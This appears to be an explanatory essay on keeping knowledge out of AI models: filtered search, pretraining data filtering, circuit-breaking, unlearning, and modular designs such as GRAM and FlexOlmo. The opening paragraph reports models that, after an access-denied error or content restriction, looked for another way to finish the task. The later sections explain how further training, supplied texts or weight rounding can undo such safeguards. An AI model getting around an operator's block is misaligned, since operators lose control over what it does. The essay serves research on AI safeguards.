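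An assistant that honestly reports a block may still try to get around it. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces just after the models had run into a barrier, such as an access-denied error or a content restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the models ran without outside controls that would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts. Still, an operator who blocks a search cannot count on the model to stop there.

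### Search that returns only part of what is needed

A crashed search tool usually returns an error, which the model can report. A filter that silently removes some results returns a list that looks normal, so the model can't tell whether nothing else exists, the search engine missed something, or somebody removed a page. Restricted document stores routinely create this situation, and OpenAI's training with disabled tools and error codes doesn't cover it.

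*Sufficient Context* (2024), by Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google and two American universities, calls a set of passages sufficient for a question if it contains everything needed to give a definite answer. To judge this at scale, they had a Gemini model label each question and its passages without seeing the correct answer. The best version agreed with human labels 93% of the time.

When passages were insufficient, models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Without any passages, Google's small open model Gemma declined many questions and gave wrong answers to 10.2% of the full set. With related but insufficient passages, it declined fewer and gave wrong answers to 66.1%. Incomplete search results can therefore do more harm than none, because they make it less apparent that information is missing.

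Pandey found a related loss in a small Qwen model with three billion weights. In a pilot study of 200 questions, the search results did not contain the answer to about 130. The model answered 10% of those correctly without the search results but only 3.8% with them, whichever instructions it received. The drop from 13 correct answers to five is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the Google result.

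Small models also make the opposite mistake, declining to answer when the document is there. When Pandey supplied passages containing the words of the correct answer, about a quarter of the seven-billion-weight model's failures were refusals or hedges, though some of those passages may not have answered the question. An operator who trains a model to decline more often has to check that it still answers when the document is there.

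A working, unfiltered search tool also doesn't help if the model doesn't use it, as Co-LMLM's missed lookups showed. Users can't tell from the answer whether the model skipped the search or search was switched off. The operator can tell only from the log of tool calls.

Developers filter search themselves when they test models, because the answers to a published test may be online. For ProtocolQA, a test in which models correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, OpenAI removed search results that came from a list of blocked websites. Such a list covers only known copies of the answers. OpenAI also used a separate program to look for signs of cheating in the records of each browsing session, and people reviewed every session it flagged.

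Anthropic had a similar problem with BrowseComp, a test of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 11 problems that reviewers flagged because of leaked answers. After Anthropic blocked the leaked answers from search, the model still solved eight of the 11. It may have found the evidence on other pages, as the test intends, or recalled part of it, and 11 problems are too few to tell which. Either way, a block like this one would not have kept those eight answers from users.

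### One hundred questions on a filtered topic

Suppose a school gives its pupils an assistant with web search and, for a take-home test, filters out results about one war. The pupils ask 100 factual questions about the war. For 15, the assistant finds the answer on a page the filter missed, such as a biography of a general, and uses it correctly. For the other 85, assume it behaves as the same model did on SimpleQA without the web.

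| Model | Right, from a page the filter missed | Right, from the weights | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 15 | 47 | 34 | 4 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 15 | 19 | 22 | 44 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 20 | 64 | 1 |

If $s$ is the share of questions that the filter fails to cover and $a$ is the share of the rest that the model can answer from its weights, the share of right answers is

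$$s + (1 - s)\,a = 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.55 \approx 0.62$$

for gpt-5-thinking. A perfect filter would lower this only to 0.55. The school could spend a great deal of effort on the filter and gain seven questions, because most of the right answers come from the weights.

The real figures could be worse in two ways. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and a model would know far more about a famous war, so it would give more right answers despite the filter. And if the filter leaves relevant but incomplete pages, the results of Joren and colleagues suggest the assistant would decline to answer less often and make more mistakes than it does without search.

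Now suppose Norrvik Shipping removes its salary files from the assistant's store, and the salaries have never been public. The weights hold nothing about them, so $a$ is close to zero, and the only correct answers come from copies the company overlooked. Here withholding the documents does restrict the knowledge. The remaining choice is whether an employee who asks for Jonas Weir's salary gets an invented figure or a statement that the assistant doesn't have it.

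Training to abstain suits the Norrvik case. A model trained this way refuses when it lacks information instead of answering wrongly, and results from gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that the gain can be large. Joren and colleagues also had some success without retraining. They used the label for whether the passages were sufficient, together with the model's own confidence, to decide when the system should answer. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2 to 10%.

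Training the assistant to decline questions when it doesn't know the answer makes it more truthful, but doesn't keep it off subjects the school wants blocked. A perfectly trained version of gpt-5-thinking would decline the 34 questions it got wrong and still answer the 62 it got right. To block a subject, the system has to decline questions the model can answer, and recognise the subject however a pupil words the question.

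An operator can also instruct the assistant to use only the supplied documents. The models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment followed such an instruction, but every prompt contained a document with an answer in it, so the experiment didn't test what the models would do with no search results. The application can enforce the rule itself by withholding any answer when the search returns nothing, but this doesn't help when the search returns incomplete results.

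To deal with incomplete results, the application needs a second check that compares each claim in the answer with the retrieved passages and withholds any they don't support. This check would also block harmless background knowledge that makes retrieved documents usable. The checker would usually be another language model, and if it were as reliable as the Google researchers' labels, it would misjudge about one answer in fourteen.

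## Deep Ignorance: hazardous knowledge kept out of the weights and supplied by retrieval

In the school example, filtering the search results achieved little because the model had learned about the war in training. A developer can filter the training text instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models. They trained models from scratch on filtered text, tried to teach them the missing subject afterwards, and then tested what the models could do with the missing knowledge in their input.

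### Two filters and a proxy for danger

A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be hazardous, so Deep Ignorance used a proxy called WMDP-Bio. This benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic techniques, which are close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves. Its makers also collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and about 66,000 on general biology.

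The team used a language model to extract specialist terms from the first collection, then reduced them to a list of 6,178. The first stage of the filter searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two, which was over 90% of the text. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents selected which of the remaining documents to discard. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

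The "strong" filter discarded every document the list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The list was broad and included terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". On a set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but only 58% of the documents it flagged had any.

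The models each had 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens, and differed only in their training text. Random guessing would score 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, choosing among four answers | WMDP-Bio, without seeing the four answers together | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
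| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The first column leaves out 405 questions, nearly a third of the benchmark, that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. Always picking the longest option would score 46% on the full set. For the second column, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options.

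The filtered models scored at or near chance on the second version, and their general scores barely changed. On the first version, the weak filter closed only about half the gap between the unfiltered model's score and chance. There was also little knowledge for filtering to remove, because the team trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the full benchmark. A commercial model is trained on far more text and might learn more from whatever a filter misses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence to the contrary, a study in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

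The method also seems to suit some targets better than others. Models that other researchers had trained on text without toxic material were not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and appear in few documents, which a filter can find, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request. They also tried adding falsified biology papers to the training text, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than missing knowledge would be to supply. The false papers gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

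### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and earlier safeguards added to finished models usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Their scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model.

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with *circuit-breaking*, which adds a small set of extra weights to a finished model. These weights leave the model's internal activity on harmless text alone but push its activity on harmful text in an unrelated direction, so that it can't make sense of the subject. Circuit-breaking did about as well as filtering until the model was trained further, when it failed quickly, even if the new text was from Wikipedia and unrelated to biology. The same training left the filtered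 models as ignorant as before.

The team concedes that 10,000 training steps is not many, since a person who can run a hundred can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power. The WMDP collection and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce, according to its makers, and truly hazardous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

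Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, looked for a way to make relearning slower still. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the tokens from a collection of educational web pages. They then trained four sizes of model, from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In simplified form, with $\theta$ for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $L$ for the loss on each kind of text:

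$$\text{ordinary step: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}}, \qquad \text{every 50 steps: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{removed}}$$

The multiplier $c$ was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. Resistance was measured as the number of tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict new papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

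| Largest model (1.03 billion weights) | Tokens needed to catch up | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering whole documents, with reversed steps (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage over filtering alone was about threefold in the smallest model and grew with model size. The loss on general text barely changed, but the models became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Every model eventually caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi claim only that the method makes relearning harder.

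A filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens of training in one study and was still behind after 305 million in the other. The subjects and sizes differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how each study measured catching up. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, while answering an exam question requires a particular fact. A claim that a model resists a given number of training tokens therefore means little unless the test is specified.

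### The same questions, with the abstract supplied

Someone could put the knowledge in a model's input instead of training the model further to get it into the weights. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP collection. An expert should know each answer without help, while a non-expert should find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested each model closed-book and then open-book, with the relevant abstract in its input.

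The paper shows the scores as a bar chart without exact figures. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the study, describes the filtered model as close to random guessing closed-book and close to the unfiltered model open-book. The filtered model still scored slightly lower open-book, which EleutherAI thinks may be because the best answers draw on both the weights and the text. Models would do worse with a real search, because the test gave each one exactly the right abstract with no misleading passages around it.

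Leaving the papers out of the training text did not stop the models from using them when they appeared in the prompt. Adding circuit-breaking to the filtered models made them resist answering correctly, even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, and circuit-breaking interfered with the models' use of those facts from the prompt.

The combination failed when the researchers both trained the models further on the biology papers and supplied the abstract, as did every other safeguard they tested. Circuit-breaking is probably the weak point, because it had already failed under further training in the other tests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep users from changing the weights, so the combination could offer more protection there than in a model that anyone can download.

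### When supplying the text supplies the capability

A year earlier, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had argued that this would happen however well a developer removed the knowledge. Their argument starts from *in-context learning*, a model's ability to take up a new task or idea from its input without any change to its weights. Suppose $M$ is the original model, $\hat X$ the forbidden knowledge and $\hat M$ the model after a perfect removal. A user who describes the knowledge in the prompt can get

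$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X) \approx M(\hat X),$$

which means that the cleaned model behaves about as the original did.

Shumailov and colleagues use animals as an example. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If the developer removes every trace of tigers, the model still knows what cats, stripes and size are, because it needs them for other animals. A user can therefore define a tiger in one sentence and ask about it. Removing "striped" as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Even a model that never read about tigers could be told about them in this way, and no unlearning method can do better than that. The researchers conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, partly because the same text can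 be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

They offered this as an argument, without experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test supports it in one respect, since models that had never learned a subject could answer questions about it from a supplied text. But the questions were trivial for a non-expert with the same abstract. What matters for safety is how much the model adds to what a person could do with the text alone:

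$$\text{gain} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{person, text, model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{person, text}).$$

If a non-expert with the abstract would answer 95 of 100 questions correctly, even a perfect model could answer only five more. A high open-book score on questions like these shows that the model can find an answer in the abstract, which whoever supplied the abstract already had.

The result depends on how much the model must add to the text. At one extreme, a document that states Jonas Weir's salary at Norrvik Shipping leaves the model nothing to add. At the other, in the tiger example, one sentence brings back a great deal, nearly all of which was already in the weights. In a case like that, supplying the text comes close to supplying the capability, and a filter that removed only the sentence would give a false sense of safety.

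Hazardous biology lies between the two, and where it lies depends on the filter. A wide filter removes much of the surrounding science, so the model needs a longer text that explains more, and the person who finds that text has to do more of the work. *KARLA* and the MYCIN rules both showed that a system uses a fact poorly when it lacks the background knowledge. But a wide filter also weakens the model somewhat in legitimate biology, as *DETER* found with its small models.

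Nobody has measured the middle of this range well. A single abstract is short and takes almost no reasoning to use. A harder test would give a filtered model several papers, none of which contained the answer, and compare a person using the model with a person reading the papers without it. The models in this study were also weak for their size. A stronger reasoner would probably get more out of the same text, so the open-book result may understate what a capable filtered model could do.

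### An ignorant model and a locked database

Deep Ignorance also suggests a use for the open-book result. A company that hosts its own model could train it on filtered text, keep the dual-use literature in a separate database, and let the model search that database only for users the company trusts. Everyone else would get the same model without access to the database.

The school example shows why the order matters. There the best assistant answered 62% of the questions correctly, mostly from its weights. Suppose filtering the training text cuts the share that the weights can answer from 55% to 5%, while the search filter still misses 15%. The total becomes

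$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.05 \approx 0.19,$$

and most of what remains comes from web pages that the search tool can still reach. Locking the database does little good if the ordinary search tool finds the same papers, so the company would also have to filter search for the general public. For the trusted users, the arrangement brings the usual benefits of an external store.

This arrangement also has drawbacks. A vetted virologist would get an assistant that can read about viruses but has learned little about them, and the open-book scores suggest a small loss even on easy questions. Circuit-breaking would make the assistant useless for this person, so the company would have to run separate versions with and without it. The database is also a risk, because it gathers in readable form the material that O'Brien and colleagues expect to be an attacker's bottleneck. They chose not to publish the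 documents their own filter removed.

In 2026, companies restrict access to the models themselves. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have programmes that vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to its GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners who work on public health and pandemic preparedness. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Google DeepMind also intends to provide trusted access to its models through Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. Approved users in these arrangements get a model that has the capability, so they don't need a separate database. Some researchers would rather get two models from one design, one with the hazardous part and one without. The next section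 covers GRAM and FlexOlmo, which have removable parts of this kind.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit security organisation NTI, proposes something similar for specialised software, such as programs that design proteins. NTI would sort the tools by risk, set criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and verify applicants' identities. It points out that managed access also gives the provider a basis for overseeing how people use a tool, which a public download does not.

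The scheme most similar to the locked database is one for biological data, proposed in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter technical controls at each level. The levels depend on what a model could learn to do from the data, so two data sets about the same virus could fall into different ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which introduces an interview with Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, estimates that about 1% of biological data would be restricted. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, calls for a single tiered system for the US government's own biological data, which different agencies now release under incompatible agreements.

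These schemes mainly control who may train a model on the data, while the locked database controls who may have a model read it. Control over training matters most for models that learn from genetic sequences. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Further training on the missing data can restore some of the capability, so the protection lasts only while that data is hard to get or use.

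Restrictions also slow down the people they are meant to serve. In the post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the *Science* proposal asks how it would have worked in the pandemic's first days. Laboratories around the world needed data on the new virus immediately, and few could have waited for someone to approve an application. A tiered system would need an emergency procedure and somebody with the authority to start it.

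### Any model, any search tool

All of these controls need a gatekeeper, and an open-weight model has none once people have downloaded it. They can connect it to any search engine or document collection. Safeguards in the weights offer limited help. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it cheap and fairly trivial to remove the safeguards from capable open models.

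O'Brien and colleagues answer this objection in a footnote. If a search tool can find the hazardous text, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model would probably add little. This reply works well for questions like those in their test, which can be answered from an abstract. It is weaker when a person could find the papers with a search engine but might lack the training to understand them without a model's explanation, or might not notice that two of them are related.

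Researchers have to run studies with people to measure how much a model helps such a person. An early 2026 study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times, took as its starting point that rising scores on biology benchmarks had not shown whether models help novices more than the internet does. Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step, after which an attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent.

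The footnote also implies that if the model adds little to a search, filtering the training text of an open model mainly forces its user to find the right documents, which is an obstacle for some people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises another RAND report, says that limits on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources, but that states and other well-resourced groups might get around them.

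Even for a lone individual, how hard the obstacle is to overcome depends on where the documents are. The 24,453 papers used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge came from PubMed, an index of biomedical research that anyone can search. The governance plan accompanying the Biosecurity Data Levels covers newly created data, so it would do little about papers already public.

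## GRAM and FlexOlmo: removable parts inside the weights

If a company keeps hazardous papers in a locked database instead of training its model on them, the model won't have learned from them even when a trusted virologist is using it. The alternative is to train the model on virology, confine most of what it learns to one part of the weights, and switch that part off for everyone except trusted users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

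### How GRAM sorts what a model learns

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, small units that take in the list of numbers for a token and add something to it. GRAM widens every block with extra neurons and groups them into *modules*, one for each subject that somebody may want to restrict. If $h$ is the list that enters the block, $C$ the computation of the general neurons and $E_i$ that of module $i$, the output is

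$$h' = C(h) + m_1E_1(h) + m_2E_2(h) + m_3E_3(h) + m_4E_4(h).$$

Each switch $m_i$ is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. The general neurons are always on.

Every batch of training text carries a label. When a batch contains virology papers, the general weights and the virology module make the predictions together, and the other modules are off. The virology module learns from every such batch, but the general weights are frozen for some of them. In the two main tests, they were frozen for 70% of these batches in one and 50% in the other, so some virology still reached weights that nobody can switch off. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights simply as frozen during this text.

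Training on general text updates the general weights as usual. In some batches, it also switches on one module at random, so that the model's general ability doesn't depend on which modules are on later.

After training, an operator can set the virology switch to 0 or delete the module. Four modules, each on or off, give $2^4 = 16$ configurations from one training run. Data filtering would need a separate run for each configuration.

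### From children's stories to virology papers

Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text and converted the result into a *compute ratio*. Suppose an ordinary model trains on all the data for 10,000 steps. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000, its ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means GRAM matches the finished ordinary model.

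The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers gave each of four topics its own module, treated the rest as general text and trained models with 26 million weights. They compared GRAM with data filtering, which required five separate models. They also compared it with LoRA, which starts with a model trained on the general stories and adds a small set of weights for each topic, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model as unsure as possible about chosen text. The last column of the table gives the ratio after further training on a small sample of the removed topics.

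| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Switching a topic off in GRAM had almost the same effect as never training on it. A ratio of 0.77 is still high, probably because children's stories resemble one another, so a model trained on stories about 44 topics can predict much of a story on a new one. MaxEnt removed less, and further training restored nearly all of what it had removed.

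The separation depends on how often the general weights learn from the special topics. When they never did, scores were 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general stories. When they always did, the score on general stories improved to 0.97, but the score on removed topics rose to 0.89, so switching the module off had little effect.

For the second experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to filtering, with a fifth of the training compute, but so did LoRA, a more familiar technique. GRAM did better than LoRA when all four modules were on. It predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, while combining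 LoRA's four sets of weights made every subject worse. The main comparisons covered only six of the sixteen configurations (no modules on, each module alone, and all four together), so performance in the other ten is still a prediction.

The third experiment covered seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training text for the larger models. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at nearly every size. With virology on and the other subjects off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the missing subjects, and the same amount of further training recovered less. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each, and GRAM's score for retained virology at 5 billion weights was oddly high, which the researchers attribute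 to their settings.

All three experiments measured text prediction, so they don't show whether a model with its virology module off would fail at a task that requires a virologist's skill. Roland and colleagues don't know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training might blur the separation. They doubt that any method can cleanly separate dangerous abilities from useful ones when the two overlap heavily. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

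A developer could also use the method for open-weight models by deleting the risky modules before publishing the rest. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the research a promising way to make such models safer. But as with filtered models, a user could still put virology papers in the prompt. In a LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, one participant replied that a company hosting the model can watch for such material.

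### Text that nobody labelled

GRAM and filtering both depend on knowing which texts belong to the restricted subject. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, filtering had to treat the unlabelled virology papers as general text, and the filtered model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM let the general weights and all the modules learn from unlabelled text, and its model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects. GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

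The proposed explanation is *absorption*. Once labelled papers have made one module good at virology, most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers seems to go into that module too. But the researchers removed the labels at random. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a farming report that mentions a virus in passing, so GRAM's advantage might be smaller.

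*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) had already measured absorption in an earlier method, SGTM, which sets aside a single removable part. The researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the part set aside for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on just under a million tokens of it. Filtering with the same labels missing would have left all 144 million tokens in the training text.

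They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 neurons. At any level of general ability, deleting that part removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did. The model lost general ability equivalent to about 5% of the training. SGTM removes one subject, which the developer has to choose before training.

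### FlexOlmo: parts that different owners train

GRAM's developer holds all the text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model designed for owners who can't or won't share their text, such as hospitals and banks. The research institute Ai2 led the work.

A developer first trains a public model on open text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second set of neuron blocks, called an *expert*, which starts out identical to the public blocks. The owner trains the expert on private text, keeps everything else frozen, and hands over only the expert's weights. All the experts are trained alongside the same public model, so they work together without joint training.

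Each owner also supplies a vector $r_i$ that reflects what its text is like. For each token, a *router* compares the token's vector $x$ with these vectors, picks the $k$ experts that match best and combines their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} \mathrm{softmax}(r_i \cdot x)\, M_i(x)$$

Here $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and softmax turns the scores into shares. If the only two available experts had scores of 2 and 1, they would contribute 73% and 27%. GRAM has no router. The operator sets its switches instead.

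Shi and colleagues trained a public model with 7 billion weights, then trained seven experts on stand-ins for private collections, such as news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token. The table compares it on each test with the public model and with the best single expert.

| Test | Public model | Best single expert | FlexOlmo |
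|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages here give an improvement of about 24%. In a smaller test with four sets of data, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data apart lowered the score slightly compared with the larger training run.

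To withdraw a collection, the operator deletes its expert and the matching vector in the router. Shi and colleagues claim that this guarantees complete removal, because no other expert trained on that collection. When they left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. The guarantee covers only the collection's text, though, and the same facts may remain elsewhere in the model. If a newspaper withdraws its expert, a story it broke may still be in the Reddit expert or the public model. GRAM doesn't guarantee complete removal even of the text, since its general weights learn from some of the restricted text.

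Sharing an expert also leaks a little of its training data. Shi and colleagues tested models on 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection. The mathematics expert alone reproduced 1.6% of them almost word for word and the combined model 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. For private data, they recommend a training method that mathematically limits how much the weights can reveal.

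### Six million removable articles

Giving every newspaper article its own expert would be impractical. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, instead give each source its own combination of neurons from a common pool. They trained a model with a billion weights on all of English Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random-number generator seeded with the article's identity picks 100 neurons from the pool.

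Two articles have on average only $100 \times 100 / 8{,}000 = 1.25$ of these neurons in common, although each neuron is used for about 75,000 articles. The shared neurons are active on every article, so updates from other articles keep interfering with a fact that appears in only one article. That article's own neurons get less interference and learn the fact first. Facts that many articles repeat end up in the shared neurons.

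The researchers tested this by comparing the probability the model gave a correct answer with the probabilities it gave plausible wrong ones. With an article's neurons turned off, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also contained. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same. Some facts found only in the deleted article survived, but the retrained model could predict these too, presumably by inferring them from related text.

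There are two ways to remove an article. The operator can make sure that the system never again uses its combination of neurons, which is the method the experiments tested. The article's content then stays in the weights, where somebody with a copy of the model could still reach it. Setting the 100 neurons to zero is permanent, but it also takes, on average, one in 80 of the neurons of every other article. After 80 such deletions, the average article would have lost

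$$1 - \left(\tfrac{79}{80}\right)^{80} \approx 63\%$$

of its own neurons. This is a rough calculation, and a larger pool would help, but it suggests that permanent deletion would not cope with a steady stream of requests.

The experiments also switched on the correct article's neurons, while a working assistant would have to search for them, much as a retriever searches for passages, because a question doesn't come with an article's title. The developer has to define the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match a source, such as a demand to remove a single paragraph.

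### Suppressed knowledge comes back

All of these designs require a new model. For an existing model, the alternative to retraining is unlearning, which recent studies agree often hides knowledge without erasing it. After Shilov and colleagues used an unlearning method called RMU to suppress biology knowledge, 50 steps of further training brought the model back to the level of one that had never undergone unlearning. The same recovery took 350 steps with either SGTM or strict filtering. Ghosal and colleagues used NPO, the method from the earlier tests with invented authors, to suppress knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Further training reversed this within ten steps, whereas a model with its Harry Potter neurons turned off relearned the books no faster than one that had never been trained on them.

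Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined six unlearning methods on three models and recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material without even changing the weights. They concluded that unlearning had mainly disrupted the models' response to the important words in a question. Stronger unlearning tended to damage the models' general abilities.

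Ordinary compression can also partly undo unlearning. Developers often round a model's weights to a small set of values to save memory. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, note that unlearning usually spreads tiny changes over billions of weights. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, they estimate that a typical change is no more than about 1/380 of a rounding step, so rounding erases most of the changes. They measured a modest recovery of about five to seven percentage points on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. They also report that their own unlearning method, which makes larger changes to fewer weights, survives compression.

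Several of these teams were promoting a rival method, which is a reason for some caution. But O'Brien and colleagues saw circuit-breaking fail in the same way, and the teams used different models and tests.

### Recall and reasoning in ordinary weights

A developer might not need special training if ordinary weights already kept recall separate from reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a partial separation. They ranked components of a finished model's weights by how much changing each one would increase the model's average error on a broad sample of text. They then removed the components with the smallest effect, on the theory that memorised items depend on components that few other texts use.

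The edited models recited much less of their training text and got worse at closed-book factual questions, but largely kept their logical reasoning and their ability to answer from a supplied passage. This is some of the best evidence so far for Karpathy's "cognitive core". But arithmetic got worse along with factual recall, so the weights don't separate knowing from thinking where we would. The edit also can't target a subject, such as removing virology while keeping history.

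### Modules compared with documents

| Task | Document in an external store | GRAM module | FlexOlmo expert | Article's neurons (Ghosal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read what it holds | Open the file | Question the model with the module on and off | Question the model with and without the expert | Question the model with the neurons on and off |
| Change one fact | Edit the file | Train the module again or edit its weights | Train a replacement expert | Train or edit the weights |
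| Delete one source | Delete the file and its copies | Not possible, because a module covers a whole subject | Delete the expert, if it holds only that source | Switch off the neurons, if the source was defined before training |

Comparing a model's answers with a module on and off shows which ones depend on it, even though nobody can read the module itself. Ordinary weights don't allow this comparison. Ghosal and colleagues suggest using it to trace an answer to its source, but they have not yet tested how reliable that would be.

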